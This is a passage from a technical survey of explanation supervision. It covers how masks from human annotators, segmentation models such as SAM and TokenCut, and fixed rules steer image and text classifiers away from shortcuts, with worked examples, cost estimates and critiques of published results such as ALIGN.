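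Checking a method with randomly placed masks takes no extra annotation time, because a program can move existing masks. An experimenter who tried only correct masks would have credited CDEP's whole gain to the annotators' work.

### A loss designed for faulty masks

Changing λ₁ affects every marked pixel equally. In *RES*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead designed a loss around three faults they expect in human marks on images. Annotators draw boundaries inaccurately. They also leave out relevant areas once they have marked enough to justify the label, as when someone explaining "wild nature" circles several wildflowers but omits one. Finally, their marks are binary, while attribution maps vary continuously.

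Let H be 1 at pixels the annotator marked as relevant, −1 at those marked as irrelevant and 0 at those left unmarked. Let e be the model's attribution at a pixel, and let ê be 1 where e reaches a threshold t and −1 elsewhere. The explanation loss for one image is

$$
\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert(\hat e - H)\,\mathbb{1}_{H\ne 0}\rVert - \alpha\bigr) \;+\; d\bigl(e\,\mathbb{1}_{H\ne 0},\ h(H)\,\mathbb{1}_{H\ne 0}\bigr)
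$$

where d is a distance, h is a function that softens the marks, and the symbol 𝟙 restricts both terms to marked pixels.

The threshold t makes the continuous map comparable with the marks. Before each update of the network, an algorithm finds the t that puts as many marked pixels as possible on the correct side, with relevant pixels above t and irrelevant ones below. Suppose two pixels marked relevant have attributions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two marked irrelevant have 0.7 and 0.1. No threshold separates them perfectly, but t = 0.5 misplaces only the irrelevant pixel at 0.7. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so a smooth S-shaped curve replaces it during training.

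The slack α allows some disagreement between the model's explanation and the annotator's marks. By the triangle inequality, the model's distance from the true explanation is at least its distance from the marks minus the marks' distance from the truth. Only disagreement beyond the annotator's likely error is evidence against the model. In the example, the one misplaced pixel contributes a distance of 2, so an α of 2 allows for it. Nobody knows the annotator's true error, so α is another setting to choose.

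To handle inaccurate boundaries, h blurs the marks so that pixels near the drawn edge get intermediate target values. The blur can be fixed or use filters adjusted during training. Adjustable filters can suit different drawing habits, but they are trained to reduce the same loss as the network, so in principle they can also move the targets towards the model's existing map.

Finally, the restriction to marked pixels handles regions missing from the mask. The forgotten wildflower has H = 0, so attention to it is not penalised. An ordinary relevance mask would treat the wildflower as background and penalise that attention.

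This avoids penalising evidence that nobody has marked, but it also misses more shortcuts, because an unmarked hospital tag has H = 0 too. If annotators mark only relevant regions, t can fall below every marked attribution, and the term containing α is then zero for any map. The remaining term rewards attention to the marked regions but doesn't discourage attention elsewhere. To use RES against a shortcut, annotators therefore have to mark some irrelevant regions as well, which adds to the annotation time.

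Gao and colleagues tested RES on gender classification and scene recognition, and report that it improved the networks' predictions and explanations. Sun and colleagues tested their own tool in a more practical setting, asking 12 engineers to revise a gender classifier over two days by marking images. All 12 made the model more accurate and its attention more reasonable than existing techniques did. Because the tool suggests the boundaries, the result is weak evidence about marks that people draw unaided.

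### Outlines on only some slices of a scan

Masks for three-dimensional scans are usually partial, because annotators outline an organ or tumour on only a few flat slices. *DUE* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) fills the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model takes two outlined slices and generates the outlines in between. These outlines differ slightly each time the model runs, and the variance at each point measures how uncertain the filled-in mask is there.

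If a share u of the repetitions includes a point in the mask, the variance at that point is u(1 − u). The variance is zero where all repetitions agree and peaks at 0.25 where half of them include the point, usually near the edge and far from an outlined slice. Zhao and colleagues use the variance to give uncertain points less weight, and report better predictions and explanations on medical scans.

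Their formula multiplies the filled-in mask by the weight. If the loss compares this product with the attribution map at every point, a weight near zero would mark an uncertain point as irrelevant, and the loss could penalise real evidence there. Applying the weight to the loss at each point instead avoids this.

Outlining only every fifth slice cuts drawing time by about 80%. The diffusion model adds to the fixed cost F and needs outlines to learn from, so the method suits large collections of similar scans better than a set of 25.

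### Several annotators who disagree

A team can also pay several people to mark the same image and combine their masks, usually by majority vote. If each of three people independently gets a pixel wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

For an irrelevance mask, requiring unanimity may be better than taking a majority vote. If a pixel counts as irrelevant only when all three annotators mark it so, the loss penalizes real evidence only 0.1% of the time. The mask misses a shortcut pixel 27% of the time, but if those misses are random, they only reduce the effective λ₁ by 27%, which is easy to correct.

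Voting needs several masks per image, and in practice some are missing. In medical data, privacy rules can also hide who drew which. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *MAGI*, address both problems by training a second network to imitate the annotators:

1. Each annotator gets a list of numbers that represents a drawing style, such as a habit of marking generously. The numbers start out random and change during training.
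2. The network combines these numbers with the image and a consensus mask, and generates the mask that this annotator would have drawn.
3. An algorithm pairs the real masks of an image with the generated ones so that the total pixel difference is as small as possible. This shows which annotator probably drew which mask.
4. The classifier trains on the generated masks, including those for annotators who never saw the image, and a learned weight for each annotator lets it rely on some more than others.

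Zhang and colleagues report that their method predicts better than earlier methods on two medical imaging datasets. But step 2 uses the consensus mask as the ground truth, so an error that all the annotators share carries over into the generated masks.

Errors that annotators share limit every method of combining masks. If no annotator recognises the dark corners of a skin photograph as a shortcut, combining more masks won't correct the error. For random errors, three masks on each of 100 images take as much work as one mask on each of 300, but the second option covers more variety, and the errors partly average out during training. Extra annotators are therefore most useful when images are scarce, as with rare diseases, or on a small sample used to measure how much annotators disagree.

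### How often human outlines are wrong

Comparing COCO with the later LVIS dataset gives an idea of the usual error in object outlines, because LVIS annotators outlined objects in many of the same images again with more care. *Sfumato Supervision* (Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin, 2024) compared the two on 24,809 images, treating LVIS as the better reference, though not as exact.

Across 57,962 pairs of COCO and LVIS outlines of the same object, the average IoU was 0.823. If the two outlines enclose equal areas, this means about 10% of the object in LVIS lies outside the COCO outline. Boundary IoU, which compares only narrow bands along the two edges, averaged 0.730 and was below 0.60 for 18.9% of pairs. COCO outlines typically had fewer than half as many corner points as the LVIS ones, so they cut across curves and narrow parts.

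Missing objects may matter more than inexact edges. COCO left out 24.6% of the objects in the categories that LVIS had checked. In a relevance mask made from such outlines, a bird with no outline is treated as background, so the penalty discourages the model from using any part of it, whereas a sloppy outline affects only the bird's edge. Checking that every object has some mark is therefore probably a better use of an annotator's time than refining existing outlines.

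Kimhi and colleagues also trained segmentation models on outlines they had deliberately distorted. Boundary AP, a score for how accurately the model places edges, was 17.1 with clean outlines. It fell to 8.6 both when they shrank every outline and when they enlarged every one, but only to 15.3 when they shrank or enlarged each outline at random. As in the logistic model, random errors did less harm than repeated ones because they largely cancelled out.

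A segmentation model is trained to reproduce the outline, so drawing it too small does as much harm as drawing it too large. In explanation supervision with a loss like RRR, an outline that is too small does more harm, because the loss then penalises the model for using real evidence in every image. Asking annotators to draw slightly outside the edge therefore reduces the more harmful error and takes no extra time.

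Errors in the masks can also distort the evaluation. When tested against the original COCO outlines, models trained on those outlines scored 29.8 for mask accuracy, and models trained on better outlines scored 28.3. When tested against the better outlines, the models trained on them scored higher, at 30.9 compared with 30.5. EPG scores are distorted in the same way if the test masks leave out the same kinds of objects that annotators missed in the training masks, because a model that has learned to ignore those objects scores higher.

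Automatic repair did little to improve the human outlines. Kimhi and colleagues' method improved 51.4% of the outlines it changed and made 38.6% worse. After retraining, mask accuracy rose from 30.45 to 30.52, while boundary AP fell from 17.05 to 16.81.

### Incomplete rationales

Like marks on photographs, rationales in text are incomplete because one convincing phrase is often enough to justify a label. The film review in the earlier timing example had eight phrases that supported its label. If an annotator marks only one, a loss that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant penalises the model for using the other seven.

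If a classifier adds up one weight per word, and annotators highlight a word in a share r of the reviews where it is evidence, the penalty on that word's weight is 1 − r times the penalty on an irrelevant word's. When annotators highlight one phrase in eight at random, evidence words get 87.5% of the full penalty, so the rationales barely distinguish them from irrelevant words. The figure falls to 12.5% when annotators highlight seven in eight.

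The loss therefore determines how much highlighting a team needs. In that example, annotating the review took more than twice as long when the annotator marked all eight phrases instead of one. Marking one phrase suits a loss that ignores unmarked words, as RES ignores unmarked pixels. If the loss penalizes everything outside the rationale, annotators need to mark all the phrases.

Omissions matter less when annotators mark the shortcut itself. Suppose "spielberg" is the shortcut and annotators mark it in 30% of the reviews that contain it. In a model that gives each word a single weight, the penalty is 30% as strong, and a larger λ₁ can compensate. But if reviews that mention Spielberg also tend to mention "Jaws", and nobody marks that title, the model can shift weight to it. A program can mark every occurrence of a known word, so people are more useful for finding related words. In a modern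 language model, a word's effect depends on its context, so the correction may carry over less completely to unmarked reviews.

### Better accuracy without better agreement

More precise masks are worth paying for if bringing the model's attention closer to them makes it more accurate. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens on chest X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. One task was to detect enlarged hearts in images from two hospitals. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital, and in testing 90% came from the other. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

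For the hearts, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the hospitals seemed to differ. For pneumonia, the mask was the set of boxes around the affected areas. The table shows the AUC on the reversed test images and the IoU between the mask and the strongest input gradients, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Hearts: AUC | Hearts: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
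|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Background pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff makes the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the masked image, much like the two-stage method of Tao and Shokri. The adversarial method is meant to do the same by training a second network to tell the two sets of features apart. GradMask, which is closely related to RRR, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

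Masks helped most on pneumonia. The AUC of 0.20 is far below guessing because the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in most test images. ActDiff raised it to 0.68, not far from the 0.76 reached by training on labels alone when neither the training nor the test images contained the shortcut, but its overlap with the boxes fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. On the hearts, shuffling the background gave the highest AUC and slightly lower overlap than training on labels alone. Across individual runs, accuracy and overlap rose together on an artificial dataset with a compact shortcut, but did not on the X-rays.

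RRR may have failed more because of its settings than because of the masks. Viviano and colleagues tried values of λ₁ only up to 10, and RRR barely changed the overlap in either task, which suggests that the penalty was too weak.

The kind of shortcut may explain the missing relationship. A different hospital or camera position changes the whole image, including the part inside the mask, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital from the lungs alone, where the penalty doesn't apply. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small samples and large shifts, all in medical images.

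They did not vary the accuracy of the masks, so their experiments don't show that rough masks are as good as exact ones. But the results do rebut a common argument for exact masks, that a closer match between attribution and the expert's outline will make the model more reliable. Their circle also needs about as little annotation as a mask can, since the same shape is used for all 5,542 training images, and GradMask still gained 4 points of AUC with it.

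Masks can also reduce performance when there is no shortcut to remove. With the hospitals balanced, ActDiff lowered the AUC for hearts from 0.93 to 0.63. For pneumonia, shuffling the background lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, the level of random guessing. In both tasks, GradMask and RRR stayed within 0.01 of the AUC from training on labels alone.

A team considering more exact masks can first train three models: one without masks, one with its existing rough masks, and one with those masks moved to random places. It can then compare them on images where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the rough masks do no better than the misplaced ones, the problem more likely lies in the loss, its settings or the kind of shortcut than in imprecise outlines. If they do clearly better, the team can use the 25-image comparison suggested for boxes and outlines to check whether the remaining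 mask errors reduce accuracy.

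## Masks from segmentation models

If random errors in the masks do little harm, people may not need to draw the masks by hand. A segmentation model divides an image into regions, and any of those regions can serve as the relevance mask M. A person or a program still has to pick the region that matters for the label, and published results disagree on whether a program can do that without help.

### What a person still supplies

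Some methods need no human input because they select whatever stands out from the rest of the image, while others need a prompt. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, and its successor SAM 2 outline the object under a click or inside a box. SAM 3 also accepts a class name, and the same name can be used for every image of that class. Without a prompt, SAM returns many unnamed regions per image, and a person or another rule must choose among them.

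The choice of prompt makes a large difference. Kimhi and colleagues used four kinds of prompt to have SAM 2 outline objects in COCO photographs, trained a segmentation model on each set of outlines, and tested the models against the more careful LVIS-based outlines.

| Source of the training masks | Mask accuracy | Boundary AP |
|---|---|---|
| Reference outlines | 30.9 | 17.6 |
| Original COCO outlines, drawn by people | 30.5 | 17.1 |
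| SAM 2, tight box | 30.9 | 18.2 |
| SAM 2, perturbed box | 28.6 | 16.6 |
| SAM 2, click at the centre | 26.2 | 15.0 |
| SAM 2, click at a random point | 25.0 | 14.2 |

With tight boxes, SAM 2 did at least as well as the COCO annotators, but those boxes came from the reference outlines, so they fit better than most people's would. The perturbed boxes are probably closer to careless human ones, and a quarter of the masks SAM 2 produced from them for small objects were more than 1.5 times too large. Some of the drop in the table comes from errors that Kimhi and colleagues added separately. They mislabeled 8% of the objects in the perturbed-box set and left 10% out of the random-click set.

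A click often selected only part of a large object, such as a shirt instead of the person wearing it. Explanation supervision with such a mask would penalise the model for using evidence in the person's face and legs. Clicking on the objects in 25 VOC photographs instead of boxing them saves less than seven minutes, so boxes are usually worth the extra time.

### Masks with no human input

TokenCut, a method from 2022, finds the main object in an image without a prompt and without ever having seen a human mask. It takes a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, computes how similar the transformer's features are for every pair of image patches, and splits the patches into two groups, P and Q. Let cut(P, Q) be the sum of the similarities between patches in different groups, and let vol(P) be the sum of the similarities between each patch in P and every other patch in the image.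 The split should make this quantity, the normalised cut, as small as possible:

$$
\frac{\mathrm{cut}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{vol}(P)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{vol}(Q)}
$$

Suppose a strip of ten patches contains an object of three patches, with a similarity of 1 between patches of the same kind and 0.1 between object and background. Separating the object from the background gives a normalized cut of 2.1/8.1 + 2.1/44.1, or 0.31. Splitting off a single patch gives more than 1, so the lower value comes from cutting along the object's outline. The exact minimum is too slow to compute for a real image, so TokenCut solves an approximate version.

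The split doesn't show which group is the object, so TokenCut chooses the group containing the patch that stands out most in the solution. In this example, that is the smaller group. An object that fills most of the photograph could therefore end up as background.

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned their seven vision transformers once with human masks and once with TokenCut masks. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of objects, SI-Score contains synthetic images with the object moved or rotated, and ImageNet-v2 is a newer test set much like the original ImageNet test set.

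| Test images | Human masks | TokenCut masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| SI-Score, object moved | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| SI-Score, object rotated | +5.2 | +5.4 |
| ImageNet-v2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet validation set | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Chefer and colleagues conclude that the automatic masks work "just as well and often better". "Just as well" is well supported, but "often better" is less certain. On ImageNet-A, TokenCut masks gave higher accuracy than human masks for four of the seven networks and lower accuracy for two. But when they repeated the training with human masks on other random selections of classes, accuracy on ImageNet-A varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points, as large as most of the differences between the two kinds of mask.

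The human outlines had no advantage partly because the relevance map has only 14 by 14 values, one per image patch, so most of the detail in a careful outline is lost. The loss function also gives its background term a weight of 2 and its foreground term only 0.3. In the base ViT model, removing the background term cut accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the foreground term left it at 24.1%. A mask that includes some background around the object therefore does little harm. ImageNet photographs also tend to have one main object, which is the case TokenCut handles best.

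Training with masks slightly lowered accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set for six of the seven networks, by up to 1.6 points with human masks and 1.1 with TokenCut masks. Part of this loss comes from the learning rate, which Chefer and colleagues set as high as they could without validation accuracy falling by more than 2 to 3%. When they trained the base ViT model to match the true labels instead of its own predictions, it kept its full validation accuracy, but its gain on ImageNet-A shrank from 8.1 to 5.5 points.

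The fine-tuning tended to help classes with small objects and hurt classes that depend on context. In ImageNet-A, it hurt the pool table class most. Other objects often stood in front of the table, and the fine-tuned network predicted one of those instead.

TokenCut reduces c, the time each annotation takes, almost to zero. Outlining by hand the 1,914 images that Chefer and colleagues used for training and validation would take about 42 hours at COCO's pace of 79 seconds per outline.

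### An ablation that points the other way

Hong, Chen and colleagues argue in *From Attribution to Action* (AAAI 2026) that masks from SAM can make a classifier worse. They propose ALIGN, which trains a small second network, the masker, to produce the masks. Their ablation, which compares versions of the method that each have one part swapped out, includes a version trained on SAM masks.

They used eight datasets. Four are the photo collections in the VLCS benchmark, which has five classes. The other four come from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, with one dataset per camera location. On each dataset they trained four versions of a ResNet-18. One had no guidance term in its loss, and the other three had a term that compared the network's Grad-CAM map with a mask. Of those three, one used SAM masks, one used the brightness of each pixel as the mask, and one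 was ALIGN itself. The table shows accuracy for all four versions and AUC for the unguided and SAM versions, in per cent.

| Dataset | No guidance | SAM | Brightness | ALIGN | AUC, no guidance | AUC, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 | 77.41 | 80.32 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 | 73.77 | 70.64 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 | 99.34 | 98.43 |
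| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 | 70.96 | 68.51 |
| Location 38 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 78.04 | 83.62 | 65.02 | 69.72 |
| Location 43 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 70.09 | 72.47 | 62.64 | 63.07 |
| Location 46 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 75.92 | 77.27 | 65.73 | 67.12 |
| Location 100 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 89.45 | 90.54 | 80.15 | 79.51 |

Compared with training without guidance, SAM masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets, and average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.1%. AUC rose on four datasets and fell on the other four. Hong and colleagues write that the SAM and brightness masks improve on this baseline, but the accuracy figures don't support this. Brightness has nothing to do with objects, so it serves as a meaningless control, like the misplaced masks in the earlier test. Brightness masks still gave higher accuracy than SAM masks on six datasets.

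The no-guidance baseline is doubtful too. All 32 of its figures (accuracy, AUC and two explanation scores on eight datasets) are identical to those in another table of the same paper for DRE, a method that tries to keep a model's explanations stable when the data change. Hong and colleagues may have reused the results on purpose, because ALIGN borrows a loss term from DRE and is close to it when the guidance is switched off. If they did, the comparison with the baseline may partly reflect differences in settings. A copying error is also possible, since a third method's row has the same four figures for VOC2007 and SUN09.

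Whether SAM masks appear to help depends on the baseline. The network trained with SAM masks was more accurate than one trained on labels alone on five of the eight datasets, though its average accuracy was still 0.7 points lower. Hong and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so it is impossible to tell how much of these differences is noise.

The larger problem is that each network in this ablation was tested on images from the same dataset it had trained on, where any shortcut still works. Chefer and colleagues found that even human masks lowered accuracy on such images, while greatly improving it on shifted ones. The drop of 0.7 points could therefore come from bad masks or from good masks that stop the network from using the background. Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on datasets it had not trained on, but they did not do this for the version with SAM masks.

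### What the theory establishes

Hong and colleagues support their case with a mathematical argument about three models. One uses the whole image, one uses exactly the object, and one uses only part of the object. They suggest that SAM masks lead to a mixture of the whole-image and partial-object models.

One result concerns images like those in the training set. If a model sees only part of the object, its lowest possible average squared error is at least as high as that of a model that sees all of it:

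$$
\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \text{object})\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \text{part of the object})\bigr]
$$

This is correct, because extra information cannot raise the lowest achievable error, and a mask that covers only the shirt does lose information. But the same reasoning applies to a mask that covers the whole object. On images like those in the training set, a model that can also use the background can achieve an error at least as low as one limited to the object, so even a perfect mask can raise the error there. By this argument, the ablation's test images cannot show whether a mask is good.

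The other main result of Hong and colleagues bounds how much the squared error can change when backgrounds differ between training and deployment. The bound is four times the change in the model's average output, plus a term that is zero if the distribution of labels stays the same. As stated, this bound is false. Suppose the correct output is always 0, and the model outputs 0 on every training image. In deployment, new backgrounds change the output to 1 on half the images and −1 on the rest. The average output and the labels are unchanged, so the bound is 0, but the squared error has risen from 0 to 1.

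A version for individual images does hold. Put the same object on two backgrounds, let f and f′ be the two outputs, let y be the correct value, and let all three lie between −1 and 1. Then

$$
\bigl|(f'-y)^2-(f-y)^2\bigr| = |f'-f|\,|f'+f-2y| \le 4\,|f'-f|
$$

If changing the background barely changes a model's output, it barely changes the model's error, which is a sound reason to keep the model from using the background. This reasoning applies to any mask that covers the object and nothing else, whatever its source. The theory gives no reason to think that a learned masker produces such masks more often than SAM does.

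### A masker that learns from the same labels

ALIGN's masker takes an image x and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. These values form a soft relevance mask M. Let f_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and let ⊙ stand for multiplying pixel by pixel. The masker's training compares the image with only the masked region left and the image with only the rest:

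$$
D = f_y(x \odot M) - f_y\bigl(x \odot (1-M)\bigr)
$$

Its loss is

$$
(D-1)^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\, S(M)
$$

The first term is smallest when the masked region alone gives a confident correct prediction and the rest of the image gives none. The second keeps the mask small, and S(M), the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, keeps it smooth. Hong and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1.

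Training starts with 200 steps for the classifier alone. For the next 100 steps, training alternates between the two networks. The masker learns while the classifier stays fixed, and then the classifier learns to predict the label and to match its Grad-CAM map to the new mask.

This loss does not distinguish an object from a shortcut. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds mainly by the water, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 when it sees only the water and 0.55 when it sees only the bird. A mask over the water gives D = 0.40 and a first term of 0.36, while a mask over the bird gives D = −0.40 and a first term of 1.96. The masker therefore learns to mark the water, and the classifier's next update shifts its attribution further towards the water.

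The preference for small masks can make this worse, because it favours a hospital tag that covers 1% of an X-ray over lungs that cover 40%. The masker's design is another weakness. It has three convolutional blocks, two with 3×3 filters and one with 1×1 filters. If each block has one layer and none of them shrinks the image, every mask value depends on only a 5×5 pixel patch. Such a network can respond to colour and texture, but it can't recognise a dog by its shape.

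In one of two checks on the masks, Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside the mask and tested classifiers on the result. According to an appendix to the preprint, *From Attribution to Action* (2025), a classifier trained on labels alone scored 85.9% on VOC2007 with the masker's regions left sharp, 80.0% with SAM's, and 85.4% on the original images. On SUN09, the scores for the two kinds of mask differed by only half a point. The VOC2007 result shows that the masker preserves what classifiers use, but it would be the same if the masker had marked the lawn that a classifier relies on to recognise dogs.

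The other check is more informative because it used human judges. Four volunteers compared the masker's output with SAM's on 100 images per photo collection. The masker did best on Caltech101 and VOC2007, with a reported 149 wins and 115 losses, a modest lead over a general model that had no information about the task.

Testing on a different dataset checks for this risk more directly, because a shortcut learned from one dataset often fails on another. On the photo collections, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of 12 transfers, and on average it beat training on labels alone by 1.3 points. On the wildlife camera images, it was the most accurate in only 1 of 12, though it had the best AUC in 6. A fixed camera always photographs the same background, so a masker can easily learn features of the place instead of the animal.

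ALIGN averaged 31.8% accuracy across the twelve wildlife transfers, compared with 31.1% for training on labels alone. The whole gain comes from one transfer, from location 38 to location 100, where accuracy rose 24 points. In the other eleven, ALIGN averaged 1.5 points less than training on labels alone. When the training images came from location 46 or 100, ALIGN raised accuracy on new images from the same camera but lowered average accuracy at the other cameras. A learned shortcut would produce this pattern, but the results vary too much between transfers to prove that there was one.

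### A box, or a quick review

A small amount of human input can identify which region matters. Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues (2024) used SAM in two ways in *Causal Feature Alignment*. In one, they gave SAM a box around the object, made from an existing outline with its coordinates shifted slightly to imitate a hand-drawn box. In the other, they ran SAM without a prompt, a program proposed one of the resulting masks, and a person accepted it or chose another.

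The program's rule for choosing a mask is almost the reverse of ALIGN's. A classifier that depends on a shortcut has an attribution map concentrated on the background, so the region with low attribution is probably the object. (The published algorithm minimises a Dice loss, which normally falls as overlap rises, so the direction is worth checking when reimplementing it.) On Waterbirds, the program proposed the correct mask in 96% of cases. The rule only makes sense if the classifier depends on the background, and the human review covers the cases where it doesn't.

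Venkataramani and colleagues do not penalise an attribution map. They first train a network on labels alone. Let φ₀ be the part of that network that turns an image into features and c₀ the final layer that turns features into a prediction. They freeze both, start a new feature extractor φ from a copy of φ₀, and train it to minimise

$$
1 - \cos\bigl(\phi_0(x_M),\ \phi(x)\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(c_0(\phi(x)),\,y\bigr)
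$$

Here x_M is the image with everything outside the mask removed, cos measures the similarity between two sets of features, and CE is the cross-entropy. The first term makes the features of the full image resemble those of the object alone. (The published formula also has φ₀ in the last term, which is probably a misprint because it would make that term constant.) The method resembles ActDiff and Tao and Shokri's two-stage method.

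| Test | Labels only | SAM with a box | SAM with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.6% or 85.5% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Backgrounds Challenge, original images | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Backgrounds Challenge, object only | 85.2% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Backgrounds Challenge, random background | 72.2% | 78.4% | 77.8% |

The Backgrounds Challenge is a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, with versions that remove or replace the background. This network's accuracy was 85.2% on the object alone. If that is the most it can achieve without background, boxes closed almost half the gap between its accuracy on random backgrounds and 85.2%.

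Waterbirds has two baselines because other researchers' published results for training on labels alone differ widely. The method gained 20 points over the lower baseline but only about 7 over the higher one, which comes from more careful tuning. It achieved these gains without information about which birds appeared on which background. Its accuracy also stayed at about 93% when Venkataramani and colleagues placed the birds in front of new backgrounds such as mountains and dams. The accuracy of a rival method that retrains the final layer on balanced groups fell from 92% to 84%.

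These masks covered about 20% of the training images, or roughly 960 birds. Drawing boxes around that many birds takes just under two hours. Accuracy rose markedly as coverage increased from 10% to 20%, then levelled off. Waterbirds is an easy case for SAM because each picture has one bird with a sharp, pasted edge.

Outlines can work much better than boxes. In an experiment on coloured digits, the background colour was the shortcut, and a box around a digit still contained much of it. Cropping to the box, or blanking out everything outside it, raised accuracy on images with a misleading colour only from 59% to 63%. With exact masks on 5% of the training images, accuracy was about 99%. SAM can turn a box into an outline, so where it traces the object well, an outline takes the annotator no longer than a box.

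### When the object is the right region

In the studies by Chefer and by Venkataramani and colleagues, most images had a single main object, the label named that object, and the shortcut lay around it. But the photographs in VOC2007, LabelMe and SUN09 often show several things at once. If a picture labelled "chair" shows a person sitting at a table, a mask of the person is a good segmentation but a harmful relevance mask. Hong and colleagues show an example in which the SAM mask covers the surroundings instead of the dogs. They describe SAM's masks as "zero-shot" and give no prompt or rule for choosing among them, so their results provide little evidence about SAM prompted with a box.

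Their loss also makes such errors more harmful. It uses per-pixel cross-entropy between the Grad-CAM map and the mask, which rewards strong attribution throughout the mask and none elsewhere. A mask of the wrong object therefore pushes the network towards that object and away from the right one. A loss that only penalises attribution outside the mask would still push the network away from the right object, but not towards the wrong one.

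In scenes with several objects, giving the segmentation model a box or a class name mostly solves the problem of selecting the right one. Given a class name, SAM 3 can also mark birds that an annotator would have skipped. For classes that depend on their surroundings, as pool tables seem to, a mask of the object alone may be too small.

This approach sometimes fails because the evidence is not an object. The iris outlines that failed to help detect fakes are one example, and medical images raise the same difficulty. A program can outline the lungs, but the signs of pneumonia may occupy one small patch of them. A lung mask still excludes a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray, but it doesn't show which part of the lungs matters.

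An object mask also doesn't help when the shortcut lies on the object. Venkataramani and colleagues mention a network that detected collapsed lungs by the chest tubes doctors use to treat them. Much of the tube lies over the lungs in an X-ray, so the network can still use it even with a correct lung mask. Venkataramani and colleagues also say that their method only works for shortcuts in a separate part of the image, which excludes differences in brightness or colour saturation.

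A program can detect the worst masks from any source by their size. Hong and colleagues found that some SAM masks were nearly empty. Such a mask marks almost all of the evidence as irrelevant, so it is better to drop it and train on that image with only its label. A mask that covers nearly the whole image does little harm but adds no useful information.

If the shortcut is a visible object such as a ruler or a chest tube, the prompt can name or box the shortcut instead, and the output is the irrelevance mask A. If the segmentation model then overlooks something, a shortcut goes unpenalised, which is less harmful than penalising real evidence.

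## Masks from rules and written instructions

A rule takes a person's time only once, while even a seven-second box has to be drawn for every image. Someone decides that four columns of a table or 25 words are irrelevant, and a program turns that decision into an irrelevance mask A for every example. In the formula for total cost, c falls almost to zero, leaving only F, the time it takes to write and check the rule. If F is four hours, the rule takes less time than outlining by hand once there are more than about 180 images, and less time than drawing four-click boxes once there are more than about 2,100.

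A rule makes the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur, and repeated errors do more harm than random ones. A person who checks 200 randomly chosen masks and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% are wrong. But that 1.5% could include every image from one clinic, so the check should sample each kind of image separately.

### Fixed positions and columns

The simplest rule marks the same input features in every example. Ross and colleagues built Iris-Cancer, a table of flower and tumour measurements. Marking its four flower columns as irrelevant in all 100 rows took one decision and stopped the network from depending on them.

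Someone has to know which columns are misleading, and an attribution map doesn't always show which ones. On this table, input gradients highlighted the flower columns, but LIME marked only one feature as important, a tumour measurement.

A positional rule can also cover a shortcut that appears in one of a few places. In Decoy MNIST, marking all four corners covers the grey square whichever corner it is in. The marks take up 64 of the 784 pixels, and digits almost never reach the corners. If the square could appear anywhere, the rule would have to mark the whole image.

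Ross and colleagues preferred a separate mask for each example, because a single mask assumes that a feature is irrelevant everywhere. They describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. The penalty can shrink a weight to zero but cannot give it the right sign. If the asthma column were marked as irrelevant, the model would therefore stop treating asthma as protective, but it would also ignore a condition that puts patients in greater danger.

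Other columns may also carry the same information as the marked one. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced CDEP in *Interpretations are Useful* and trained networks on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly recommended jail for 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Hiding the race column changed these figures only to 44% and 23%, because other columns, such as age, differ between the groups. They then used CDEP to make the network rely more on race and its interactions with other columns. The rates fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy. The standard deviations reach 4 points, so the advantage over hiding the column is uncertain, but hiding it clearly did not remove the gap.

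### Rules that search the image

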